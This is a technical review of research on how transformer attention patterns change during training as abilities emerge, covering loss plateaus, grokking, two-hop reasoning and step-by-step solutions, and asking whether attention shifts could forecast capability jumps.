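Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. With a sequence of 512 vectors, learning goes as follows:

1. At the start, the last vector gets 1/512 of the attention. Because $W$ is zero, the output is zero wherever the model attends. Moving attention around changes nothing, so the gradient for the attention scores is exactly zero.
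2. $W$ does have a gradient, but a weak one, because the relevant vector makes up only 1/512 of the mixture that $W$ receives. It moves slowly towards $W^*$.
3. Once $W$ is slightly right, giving the last vector more weight slightly improves the output. The attention scores now have a gradient too.
4. More attention to the last vector makes $W$ learn faster, and a better $W$ makes attention learn faster. This feedback eventually produces a sudden fall in the loss.

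Close to the start, the equations for the two numbers reduce to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+\Delta a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

Here $\tau$ is the training time divided by $\sqrt{d}\,T$. For small $\tau$, the solution is roughly $w = \tau$ and $\Delta a = \tau^2/2$, so at $\tau = 0.1$, $w$ is about 0.1 while $\Delta a$ is only about 0.005. Simulations that dropped several assumptions, with a random starting matrix and ordinary batches of data, closely matched the predictions of the full equations.

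The softmax hides some of the progress as well. With 512 vectors, the formula for $\alpha$ gives:

| Score advantage of the last vector (Δa) | Attention on the last vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 9.7% |
| 6 | 44% |
| 8 | 85% |

The first half of this rise in the score produces less than 10% of the attention, so the output hardly changes. In a model like this one, the change would be visible in the scores earlier than in the attention weights.

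### Does attention have to come second?

In this account, the rest of the network changes before attention does. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved a related result for a different task. Their model has a single attention head and an output layer. Its task is to classify words of any length by whether they contain one particular letter, without the letter being specified.

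If a model starts with uniform attention, takes one training step on attention, and then trains only its output layer, it fails for some target letters. However long the last stage lasts, the error stays above a fixed minimum for at least one letter. Training only attention or only the output layer also fails for some letters. The model succeeds if it takes one step on the output layer, then one on attention, and then finishes training the output layer.

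Han and Ghoshdastidar show that, in their task, one attention step can't find a good enough pattern before the output layer has learned something about the target letter. This is compatible with Gopalani and Hu's finding that a model with the right attention from the start skips the plateau, because Gopalani and Hu supplied a pattern that an earlier training run had already found.

If attention has to wait for the rest of the network, it is harder to explain why a finished feed-forward part didn't help Gopalani and Hu's model. The equations of Zucchet and colleagues suggest a possible reason. If $W$ were correct from the beginning, attention would have a gradient immediately, but the relevant vector would still get only 1/T of the weight, so the plateau would be shorter but would not disappear. With correct attention from the beginning, the model would only have to learn a matrix from clean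 examples, which involves no plateau. Gopalani and Hu's model also needs other components besides the feed-forward part to use what its head finds.

These results suggest that attention may not be the earliest sign of a coming ability. Attention can change before the loss drops but after something else in the network has changed. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, $w$ changes measurably before attention does, although measuring $w$ requires knowing the correct matrix.

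### How long the plateau lasts

The simplified equations also predict that the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,T$, apart from a slowly growing factor. Doubling the sequence length $T$ should about double the plateau, and so should quadrupling the vector dimension $d$. Simulations of the simplified model gave almost exactly these relationships.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a standard transformer with two layers and four heads. The plateau length again followed a power law, meaning that it was proportional to $T$ and $d$ each raised to a fixed power, but the powers were different:

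$$T_{\text{plateau}} \propto T^{0.80}\, d^{1.29}$$

In these experiments, doubling the sequence length makes the plateau about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the size of the vectors makes it about 2.4 times as long. The training method also matters. The experiments used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. In a comparison using a one-layer model, plain gradient descent took up to almost 100 times as long as Adam on the hardest versions of the task. The theory is therefore a good guide to what lengthens a plateau, but its exponents must be fitted to similar runs before it can be used to calculate when a new model will leave one.

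A second task is closer to what language models do. The model reads a list of letter pairs, such as A–X, Z–Y and U–R, then a single letter, such as Z, and has to output its partner, Y. Transformers usually solve this with a previous-token head and an induction head. The training time before the ability appeared grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made that time almost five times as long. This is fairly close to the squared relationship that Muşat and colleagues derived for induction heads in a simplified model.

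Zucchet and colleagues suspect the power is so high because the sparse patterns of these two heads have to form together, and each adds its own delay. The same dependence could slow learning on questions that need two look-ups in a row.

In this task, the two patterns formed at the same time, and attention to the relevant tokens increased along with accuracy rather than before it. An early rise in attention is therefore not a general feature of plateaus, even in small models with a known solution.

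### Repetition in the data shortens the plateau

If a weak learning signal causes the plateau, training data that strengthen the signal should shorten the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with two kinds of repetition.

A single input can repeat information, as when a passage mentions the same name several times. If the relevant vector appears $B$ times, uniform attention already gives it a share of $B/T$ instead of $1/T$. This makes the predicted plateau $B$ times shorter, which matched simulations of the simplified model.

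Repetition can also occur across inputs, as when many documents mention the same person. In the model, the relevant vector is one particular vector with probability $p$ and a new random one otherwise. $W$ learns to handle the familiar vector first, which gives attention something to work with sooner. Better attention then helps $W$ learn the rest. The theory says that this divides the plateau length by

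$$\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$$

For vectors with 64 entries, that factor is about 1.2 when the familiar vector appears 10% of the time and about 4 when it appears 50% of the time. In simulations, the model left the plateau earlier even when the researchers tested it on data without repetition.

In the task with letter pairs, repetition within an input made the ability appear up to four times as fast, and repetition across inputs up to twice as fast. But too much repetition led the model to learn shortcuts. If the queried letter appears several times in the list, its partner is the most frequent answer, so the model can output that answer without looking anything up. This shortcut fails when every pair appears once. In the simplified model, repetition across inputs sped up learning at first but slowed it in the long run.

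Two runs with the same architecture could therefore gain an ability at quite different times if one run's data repeat more often than the other's. A forecast based on an earlier run would have to account for that difference.

### Which patterns are hard to find?

Baherwani and colleagues, whose patching experiments suggested that attention was a bottleneck in Pythia, also trained transformers on two artificial tasks where they could control the correct pattern.

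In the first, the sparse linear map, the model receives 16 random bits and has to output 16 more. Each output is the parity of three input bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. If an output depends on bits 2, 7 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. The positions differ between outputs but stay fixed throughout a run, and the model has to learn them. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, because the third could still make the answer 0 or 1.

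A one-layer model with eight heads learned this one output bit at a time, and the loss dropped suddenly with each bit. In the drop the researchers examined most closely, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from nearly uniform attention to attending to the correct positions. Their attention entropy, a measure of how widely they spread their attention, fell at the same time as the loss. Models trained with different seeds learned the bits in a different order and at different times.

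The effect of changing the number of relevant bits depended on the input length. With 8 input bits, the model could learn any pattern. With 16, it struggled most when each output depended on about half of them. With 32, it almost always failed to learn the pattern within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

The number of possible patterns may explain this. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16, 560 ways to choose three, and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. A sparser pattern is therefore not always harder to learn. The task of Zucchet and colleagues is hard because one token has to stand out from many others, while the parity task is hard because the model gets no credit for finding part of the right combination.

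To test whether attention was the bottleneck, Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. With eight relevant bits out of 16, models without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while models with it learned the task in under 1,000. The task almost guarantees an effect this large, because the bonus directs attention to the relevant bits and the model then only has to compute their parity.

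The second task is a fairer test because the model also has to infer a rule as it reads the sequence. It uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Each sequence has 16 rows generated by one of 256 rules. For every rule, the correct attention pattern is to look at the three cells in the row above.

Even so, longer rows led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells per row no model made progress within 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps whatever the length of the row. Changing the number of rules or colours made the task harder overall but usually had little effect on the plateau. This suggests that the models spent the plateau finding the right cells and worked out the rules later.

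The researchers kept the number of tokens per batch constant, so longer rows also meant fewer examples in each batch, which may account for some of the slowdown. But the bonus removed the delay without changing the batches, so having fewer examples can't have mattered much once attention was right.

### Do more heads help?

In both tasks, models with more heads reached a lower final loss. Baherwani and colleagues think that each head searches for patterns separately, so more heads raise the chance that one finds the right pattern. This would fit their finding in Pythia that larger models gain abilities earlier on average. A model with 128 heads could learn the linear map even when each head's queries and keys were single numbers. Heads this small slowed learning on cellular automata, probably because they couldn't carry enough information about the rule.

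Zucchet and colleagues got a slightly different result. Doubling the number of heads in their transformers made the plateau about 12% longer. This may be partly because they did not retune the size of the training steps for each model. Extra heads may also help less in their task, which requires only one pattern, than in the linear map, which requires a separate pattern for each of its 16 outputs.

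Adding layers did not help with the linear map either. One layer is enough to learn it, but models with 8 or 12 layers failed to do so in 10,000 steps. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that learns a fixed rule for combining positions instead of computing attention from queries and keys, learned the map about ten times as fast as a transformer. Part of the delay therefore comes from how transformers learn which positions to attend to, and a different architecture could have its jumps at different times. However, MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer on cellular automata.

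All the correct patterns in these two tasks depend on position. Baherwani and colleagues caution that content-dependent patterns, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

### Attention can move without announcing a jump

When a task needs several attention patterns, heads may change more than once. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which each token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more strongly than others. All three heads of their model first learned to attend to the most influential group. Later, one head switched to the second group, and eventually each head attended to a different group.

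The model's predictions improved at each stage, but an observer who saw the first pattern form could not tell whether the next one would follow. With too little training data, the model never reached the later stages. In a simplified version of the model, heads that started out identical also got stuck after the first pattern, because nothing made one of them diverge from the others. Further progress therefore requires small random differences at the start, which may partly explain why seeds affect timing.

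In other cases, attention moves towards a token and then away from it again. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, studied a one-layer transformer on artificial sequences of four tokens, one of which made up 75% of the data. Each token depended only on the one before it, so to predict the next token, the model needed only the current one. They found a repeating cycle:

1. The embeddings of all the tokens line up in one direction, which depends on how common each token is. The attention parameters hardly change, because their gradient is close to zero at first, as in the model of Zucchet and colleagues.
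2. Attention starts to grow, and every token attends more to the most common one. The researchers call this stage focus. The loss falls markedly.
3. The embeddings of the rarer tokens shrink, and these tokens attend less to the common one. This is dilution.
4. The embeddings of the rarer tokens grow in new directions, which allows the model to tell them apart. The cycle then begins again with the next most common token.

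During the focus stage, the rarer tokens attend less to themselves, even though each is the only token that matters for its own prediction. A progress measure based on the correct attention pattern would fall for these tokens while the loss improved. Apparent progress in attention can therefore depend on the stage at which it is measured.

The researchers saw similar movements when they trained the same simplified model on Wikipedia articles and on short children's stories. In one Wikipedia test sequence, attention from the word "continue" first spread widely, then focused on whitespace, spread out again, and finally focused on the word itself. Chen, Lin and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary support for their theory, since the model had only one layer and one head. They did not test whether any particular ability appeared at these turning points. But a monitor that flagged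 any concentration of attention would have flagged the focus on whitespace, and that focus probably reflects little more than how common spaces are.

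## What happens to attention when a model learns to reason over several steps internally?

When a small transformer learned to combine two facts from its prompt, its attention heads reorganised as its accuracy jumped. No one has shown that they reorganised before the jump. When a model has to combine facts it memorised during training, researchers have mostly tracked hidden states instead of attention. Some hidden states change long before the answers become correct, but the same change occurs on questions the model never learns to answer.

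### Two look-ups, layer by layer

The simplest case has two steps, or hops. A leads to B and B leads to C, so A leads to C through B, which is called the bridge. If "leads to" means "is the mother of", the model has to find C, A's grandchild.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, wrote such problems as bare sequences of symbols and mixed in irrelevant chains. With one distracting chain, from D to E to F, a prompt might be "A B D E B C E F A". Each pair in the first eight symbols is a fact, and the model must follow the final A through two hops to C. A model that could only continue repeated text would answer B, because B followed A earlier.

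The trained model had three layers with one head each, and it found C like this:

| Layer | Which position attends | Where it attends | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The second symbol of each pair | The symbol just before it | B now carries "comes after A", and C carries "comes after B" |
| 2 | The final A | The B that comes after A | B |
| 3 | The final A | The C that comes after B | C, the answer |

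Layers 1 and 2 work like the previous-token head and induction head that copy repeated text. In layer 3, the head searches for B, which reaches the final position only in layer 2. Guo and colleagues call this a sequential query mechanism. Each extra hop requires one more layer.

Theorists had proposed a different solution. In layer 2, C looks back to the first B and picks up A from it, so the final A can find C directly. This needs far fewer layers for long chains, but the model didn't learn it.

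### From guessing to looking up

Each prompt in the experiment contained five chains of symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 30. Guo and colleagues reshuffled the symbols for every prompt and generated 512 new prompts per training step, so the model could not memorise which symbol leads to which.

By about step 400, the model had learned to choose at random among the five symbols that end a chain, which gave it a 20% chance of being right, compared with about 3% for a random choice from the whole vocabulary. It did this with broad attention. In layer 2, the second symbol of each pair attended equally to the first symbols of all the pairs so far. In layer 3, the final position attended equally to all the second symbols. Each second symbol raised its own probability and lowered that of the first symbols it had attended to. B is second in one pair and first in another, so the two effects roughly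 cancelled. C and F are never first in a pair, so both kept their raised probability.

Around step 800, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%, and the look-ups in the table replaced the broad patterns. Skipping all the feed-forward parts at any stage had almost no effect on accuracy, so the change must have happened in the rest of the model, which is mostly attention. The researchers report consistent results across seeds.

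One quantity in attention clearly changed before accuracy did. It was the value at C in layer 3, not an attention weight. At the start of training, this value added almost nothing to the model's score for C. It added about 7.1 by step 400 and about 11.5 by step 2,000. The final mechanism needs this contribution, so one of its parts was mostly in place hundreds of steps before the jump. But the guessing strategy needs it too, so this measure can't distinguish a model that will make the jump from one that will keep guessing.

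According to the main text, the previous-token pattern in layer 1 is present in both stages, but according to the appendix, the measured attention in that layer is uniform at step 400. If the main text is right, the first look-up was in place early and only the later ones were missing. Guo and colleagues plot the relevant attention weights in layers 2 and 3 during training but don't claim that any of them rises before accuracy does.

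### A model with three parameters

To test whether the look-up mechanism could produce the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced it to three adjustable numbers, one for each layer. They used a simplified softmax, which gives the weight on one item with score $u$ when $M$ other items have a score of zero:

$$\tilde S(u,M)=\frac{e^{u}}{e^{u}+M}$$

The three attention weights are then

$$w_1=\tilde S(\alpha,N),\qquad w_2=\tilde S(\beta w_1,2N),\qquad w_3=\tilde S(\gamma w_1w_2,2N)$$

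Here $w_1$ is the weight that B and C each give to the symbol before them, $w_2$ is the weight that the final A gives to B, and $w_3$ is the weight it gives to C. Training adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and $N$ reflects the length of the prompt. The model's probability of answering C is $\tilde S(30w_3,V)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size.

Learning starts slowly because each look-up depends on the ones before it. If all three parameters begin at zero, changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$ has no effect on the answer, because $\gamma$ multiplies their contributions by zero. Only $\gamma$ has a nonzero gradient, and that gradient contains the factor $w_1w_2$, which is about 0.0009 when $N=23$, the sequence length in the full task.

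In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, and then all three parameters rose together as the loss fell, so none of them predicted the drop. Guo and colleagues had left out the guessing mechanism, and as they predicted, the early improvement from guessing did not appear.

The formula also shows how much the order of events depends on the thresholds. With a vocabulary of 30, the probability of C is already 40% when $w_3$ is 0.1 and 93% when it is 0.2. A monitor set to trigger when the head puts most of its weight on C would trigger after the model had learned to answer.

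The simulation shows that the sequential query mechanism can produce a jump. Guo and colleagues regard it as confirming that the mechanism caused the jump in the transformer, but the evidence is weaker than that because the simplified model can improve in only one way. A stronger test would be to block or boost these look-ups while the transformer is training, as Chen and colleagues did with grammatical attention in BERT.

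### When the facts are in the parameters

A model can also have to combine the two facts from training, without seeing either in the prompt. The prompt then contains only A and two relations, $r_1$ and $r_2$. For example, if A is Barack and the relations are "wife" and "born in", then B is Michelle and C is 1964.

This requires a different attention pattern. In the lower layers, the position of $r_1$ has to attend to A so that the model can recall B there. In the upper layers, the position of $r_2$ has to attend to the position of $r_1$ to get B, and the model can then recall C.

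Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on this task. They generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities and included each fact on its own in the training data. They also included many two-hop questions that combined facts from 95% of the set, the connected facts. The remaining 5%, the isolated facts, were not used in any of the two-hop training questions.

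The model got over 99% of the training questions right after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had scored no higher than 9.2% on new questions that combined connected facts. Its score on those questions kept improving and became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as much training. After 2 million steps, it still scored zero on questions that combined two isolated facts.

To see what changed during this long delay, Wang and colleagues measured how much a hidden state at $r_1$ affected the answer. They ran the model on a prompt with a different first relation, inserted the resulting hidden state into the original run, and recorded how often the answer changed. The layer-5 state at $r_1$ affected the answer very weakly when training accuracy levelled off, but its effect grew greatly as the model learned to answer new questions. They describe such changes as "monotone and smooth".

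Information can get from $r_1$ to $r_2$ only through attention, so the stronger influence must have passed through attention heads in the upper layers. The attention patterns may have changed, or the same heads may have carried B all along while the upper layers learned to use it. Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect and did not separate these possibilities.

### How grokking differs from a loss plateau

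Learning to handle new examples long after fitting the training examples is known as grokking. According to *ILDR* (2026), a study of how to detect it early, researchers first saw it in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. From outside, grokking can resemble a loss plateau, since both involve a long wait before accuracy jumps. The two-hop tasks show how they differ:

| | Loss plateau (facts in the prompt) | Grokking (facts in the parameters) |
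|---|---|---|
| Training data | New prompts at every step | The same questions many times |
| Training performance during the wait | Poor | Nearly perfect |
| Performance on new questions | The same as in training | Much worse than in training |
| What the model still lacks | A way to find the answer | A method that works beyond the memorised answers |

A developer can see from the training loss that a model on a plateau is failing. During grokking, however, the training loss stays low throughout, so the developer has to test the model on questions kept out of the training data to see that it lacks the ability and, later, that it has gained it.

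The delay also has a different cause. On a plateau, the training signal is too weak for the model to find the right attention pattern. During grokking, the model already answers the training questions correctly, so something other than its mistakes has to push it towards a general method. Wang and colleagues attribute this push to the general method's efficiency. In their main run, memorising everything means storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. Reasoning through B requires at most two copies of the 40,000 facts, one for the lower layers and one for the upper layers. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and so favours the more compact solution. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, as expected under this explanation.

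The delay also shrank when the training set had more two-hop questions per fact. The main run had 7.2 for every connected fact. With 18, there was hardly any delay, and the model scored 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Grokking is therefore one way for internal reasoning to emerge, when the model sees many facts but relatively few combinations of them. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) are too general when they conclude, in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, that internal reasoning emerges through grokking.

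The closest link between grokking and attention comes from theory. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer on a structured prediction task can't answer every new example correctly unless its attention concentrates on the informative positions. On this account, progress depends on a change in attention, as it does on a plateau, but memorisation causes most of the delay. The feed-forward part memorises the training answers, which weakens the signal that would otherwise train attention to focus on those positions. An added training term that acts on attention could speed up grokking or prevent it. A one-layer model can't show whether the same applies to two look-ups in a row.

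### What changes at each stage

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used the same kind of data and model but tested every combination of connected and isolated facts separately, with 3,000 questions for each. This revealed an extra stage that Wang and colleagues had missed because they only tested isolated facts in pairs.

| Stage | New two-hop questions it can answer | Hidden states that encode B |
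|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Almost none | Scattered, even for the same B |
| Generalisation to new combinations | Those that combine two connected facts | States from connected facts form a cluster for each B |
| Generalisation to isolated facts | Also those with an isolated fact as the first hop | States from isolated facts join the clusters |

The model never learned to use an isolated fact for the second hop, because its upper layers need their own copy of the fact that B leads to C and only acquire it if the fact has served as a second hop in training. Without that copy, even perfect attention to B would not help.

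Ye and colleagues located B by transplanting hidden states between questions. They took the state at $r_1$ from the question about A and put it into a two-relation question about another entity. If the model then answered with the result of applying that question's second relation to B, the state must have encoded B in a form the model could reuse. This almost never worked in the memorisation stage. In later stages it worked mainly in the middle layers at $r_1$.

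They also tried to read B directly from the hidden state with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a state partway through the network. For connected facts, this gave the right B 92% of the time in the memorisation stage, when the model could answer almost no new questions. This is because the model also trains on the single fact "A, $r_1$", to which the answer is B. The hidden state at $r_1$ can't depend on whether $r_2$ comes next, so it is the same in both cases and has to encode B.

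This rules out the most obvious early signal, which is whether B is readable. B is readable from the start, and Wang and colleagues found that it was present even for pairs of isolated facts, which their model never learned to combine. A warning based on B would therefore flag questions that the model continues to fail.

The clusters are more informative. Ye and colleagues measured them by computing the average cosine similarity between each state that encodes B and the mean of such states from connected facts. In the eight-layer model, this similarity rose with accuracy at both later stages. In a larger model with the Qwen2.5-1.5B architecture, trained on the same data, the states from connected facts clustered early, and accuracy on new combinations of those facts followed more slowly. Ye and colleagues suggest that a larger model can form a consistent representation of B before it learns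 to use it.

Clustering does appear before accuracy rises here, but it is in hidden states, and the result comes from one larger model. The main text reports a similar gap for three-hop questions, but the appendix describes clustering and accuracy as rising together in that experiment. Even where clustering comes first, Ye and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, since the model must still learn the second hop.

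### Does the bridge appear before the right answer?

The longest apparent lead comes from *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of transformers that reuse the same parameters at different depths. Such a model can use one stored copy of a fact for either hop, so it can eventually combine isolated facts too. Training accuracy levelled off after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the model began to produce B consistently in its middle layers on new questions about isolated facts. Its accuracy on these questions only stabilised after a million steps.

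The gap is partly due to how it is defined, because it runs from the point at which B appears reliably to the point at which accuracy has finished rising, and accuracy must have started to rise earlier. *AlignSAE* (2025) reports the same order in a two-hop task. It trains an autoencoder, a separate network that re-encodes the model's hidden states, so that each concept gets its own slot. The slots matched the reasoning steps accurately early on, and accuracy on held-out questions jumped later. Like the clusters, the slots show what the hidden states contain, not where the heads attend.

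He and colleagues also found a case in which a monitor for B would fail. When they added many two-hop questions with isolated facts in the second position only, the accuracy curve on the original test looked like ordinary grokking, but the models no longer reached the correct answers through B. These models did badly when they later had to combine newly learned facts with old ones.

He and colleagues dispute that a new reasoning method appears during grokking. When they gave isolated facts full practice in both positions, models trained for only 300,000 steps also answered through B. They argue that the path forms early for connected facts and that grokking gradually brings other facts into it. If so, a monitor might detect the path long before the model can use it for a particular question. They tested only models with shared parameters and say their results may not extend to standard transformers.

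Other internal changes don't come before the improvement in accuracy. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracked effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a network uses, in models that grokked. In plain feed-forward networks, the rank began to fall after the jump in accuracy in all 15 seeds. In transformers, it began to fall about 1,900 steps before the official onset of grokking, but test accuracy was already rising by then. It had passed 10% in 28 of 29 seeds and averaged 34%.

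### From made-up symbols to pretrained models

Pan and colleagues describe two studies of pretrained models that fit the layer-by-layer picture. In GPT-2 and LLaMA, Hou and colleagues found attention patterns suggesting that lower layers select the relevant statements and higher layers carry out the reasoning. Biran and colleagues found that early layers identify B and later layers use it. Both studies examined finished models, so they don't show what changed first.

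Guo and colleagues tested whether Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, behaves like their small transformer. When the prompt included one distracting chain, the model's probability of giving the right answer fell by half, as if it were guessing between the two chains. After they trained it further on 1,000 prompts with a single distracting chain, it usually answered correctly even with four. They infer that Llama 2 had been just short of the jump from guessing to looking up the answer.

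The test measured only answers, so it doesn't show that the same attention patterns formed. The inference also assumes that a guessing model will eventually improve, but a model could keep guessing indefinitely if its training data never rewarded the second look-up.

Newer evidence makes that a serious possibility. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion or more tokens, mostly web text, and tested them on what he calls arguably the simplest two-hop question. Three sentences give people's birth years, three more each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and then the question is asked. The largest transformers answered about 50% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text.

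Some of these transformers had additional components, called Canon layers, that mix each position with the three before it. These layers could perform much of the function of the previous-token head in Guo and colleagues' model, yet the transformers that had them still weren't reliable. A missing previous-token pattern is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining. He tested the models before the further training that developers normally give them, so the result doesn't describe finished products. But it suggests that an ability that a three-layer transformer gains in 800 steps of dedicated training may not appear at all in a much larger model trained on general text.

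When the facts are in the parameters, pretrained models don't always proceed in the expected order either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) measured the earliest layer at which each entity became readable in GPT-J, an older open model, on questions it answered correctly. For three-hop questions, at the last position in the prompt, the final answer appeared on average around layer 5 and the two intermediate entities around layers 10 and 11. If the model worked strictly hop by hop, the intermediate entities would appear first.

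One explanation is that the model associates A directly with C because they often occur together in text. Pan and colleagues report a study in which performance dropped by nearly a factor of three after questions open to such shortcuts were removed. Training from scratch doesn't prevent shortcuts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2, trained from scratch on multi-step arithmetic, could reason step by step when the problems followed a fixed pattern. When the pattern varied, the model tended to overfit one version and failed to generalise. Attention may therefore move to the right tokens for one pattern even if the model lacks a general ability to reason in steps.

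Large models may also not have a single memorisation phase before grokking. According to the survey, Li and colleagues found that during large-scale pretraining, models move from memorising to generalising at different times for different kinds of data. An average over all data could hide these separate transitions. Ye and colleagues call their findings preliminary guidance for large models, whose knowledge is much richer and probably interacts in other ways.

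The nearest evidence on attention during ordinary pretraining concerns grammar. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly the word that decides whether a sentence is grammatical attended to the earlier word it depends on. Around the time the model began to generalise, this attention rose clearly in some layers and stayed the same or fell in others. The largest changes were in a few heads, which differed between grammatical rules. The study describes the changes as accompanying generalisation but does not establish that they came first. No comparable record exists for a language model that learns two-hop reasoning from ordinary text.

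## What happens to attention when a model learns to write out its solution step by step?

Attention has a simpler task when a model writes out its solution, because each new step usually depends on only a few earlier tokens, whereas a direct answer may depend on many at once. In small transformers trained on worked solutions, attention narrows to the right tokens at about the time accuracy jumps. In larger models, researchers have described where heads attend while the model writes, and have found heads that matter after reasoning training but didn't seem to before. These findings can help forecast the ability only if the change in attention comes first, which nobody has shown so far.

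### Why written steps are easier to learn

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trains transformers on strings of random bits in which only a few positions count. As in Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, the model has to discover those positions, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits there are 1.

Suppose the string is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and positions 1, 2 and 4 count. To answer directly, the model has to combine three bits at once, and it gains nothing from finding only two of them. With written steps, the training text also contains the running parity after each relevant bit:

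| Written token | Token just before it | Input bit it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0 (the starting value) | Bit 1, which is 0 | 0 |
| Second step | 0 | Bit 2, which is 1 | 1 |
| Answer | 1 | Bit 4, which is 1 | 0 |

Each written token now depends on the token before it and on a single input bit. Shifting some attention towards that bit immediately improves the prediction, so training can reinforce the shift. A string of 30 bits has 4,060 possible sets of three positions, but only 30 candidates for the bit that each written step needs.

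Wen and colleagues counted how many training examples a four-layer, four-head transformer needed before it solved every validation problem. Without written steps, the count grew exponentially with the number of secret positions, but with them it grew about linearly.

They also proved a version of this result for a simplified one-layer transformer. The model can represent the direct solution, so capacity isn't the obstacle. But if it has limited memory during training, learning that solution takes exponentially many examples, while learning from written steps takes a number roughly proportional to the length of the string. In the proof, learning from written steps has three phases:

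1. Attention starts out uniform. The feed-forward part begins to respond slightly more to the relevant bit than to the others.
2. This gives attention a useful gradient, and nearly all the weight moves to the relevant bit.
3. The feed-forward part learns to combine that bit with the previous token, and accuracy becomes perfect.

As in the model of Zucchet and colleagues, something else in the network has to change before attention can. Attention becomes correct before the answers do, but the last phase takes a single training step. In the experiments, attention entropy fell sharply as accuracy jumped, with or without written steps. Neither result suggests a useful warning period before accuracy jumps.

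### Iteration heads

When every bit affects the answer and the strings vary in length, the model needs a different kind of circuit to find the right bit, because it has to keep track of how far it has got. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a two-layer transformer could do this, then checked whether a trained one did.

Take the string 1, 0, 1, 1, followed by a marker for the end of the input. The running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Counting from the first bit, the marker is at position 5 and the model writes its first running parity at position 6. Once it has written the second one at position 7, it produces the third like this:

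1. A head in the first layer attends to the end marker and retrieves its position, 5.
2. The first feed-forward part computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, so the model needs the third bit.
3. A head in the second layer attends to position 3 and retrieves the bit there, which is 1.
4. The second feed-forward part combines this bit with the last running parity, also 1, and outputs 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. The model reuses it for every token it writes, so two layers can handle many steps. By contrast, the model that Guo and colleagues trained to reason internally needed another layer for each extra hop.

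The researchers trained a model with one head in each layer on strings of up to 32 bits, and its heads learned this pattern. For strings of a given length, the attention weights were almost identical whatever the bits were. The model mastered short strings quickly, and its accuracy on longer ones rose in sudden steps.

Attention in this circuit only retrieves the next item, and the feed-forward part processes it. Cabannes and colleagues took a model that had learned to copy strings and retrained only its second feed-forward part on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy, so the attention pattern it needed was in place before it had seen any parity problems. Finding an iteration head would therefore suggest that a model can work through a list, but not what it can compute along the way or whether it will ever learn parity.

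Both research groups gave their models correct steps in a fixed format. A model that solves a word problem also has to choose its steps, and the number it needs next could be almost anywhere in the text. Wen and colleagues report that training on written solutions also makes attention sparser in pretrained language models working on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. This suggests that the benefit isn't limited to bit strings.

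### Where a model attends while it writes

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave GSM8K problems to Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and measured how far back each head attended on average while the model wrote its solutions. They called heads "local" if their average distance was among the shortest 30%, and "global" if it was among the longest 30%.

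Local heads mostly attend to neighbouring tokens in the middle of a familiar phrase. When a new phrase begins, they look further back. To locate these moments, Li and colleagues averaged the attention patterns of the local heads and computed, for each token $t$,

$$D_t=\sum_{s\le t} A_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

Here $A_{t,s}$ is the average weight on token $s$, and $W$ is a cap on the distance, usually 10, which stops a few very distant tokens from dominating. Suppose the weights in the middle of a phrase are 0.8 on the previous token, 0.1 on the token before that, and 0.1 on a token 40 places back. Then $D_t$ is 0.8 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 2.0. At the start of the next phrase, the weights might be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 at distances of 1, 5 and 40, which gives 0.3 + 1.5 + 4.0 = 5.8. Li and colleagues call a token at such a peak a preplan token. It is often a word that introduces the next step.

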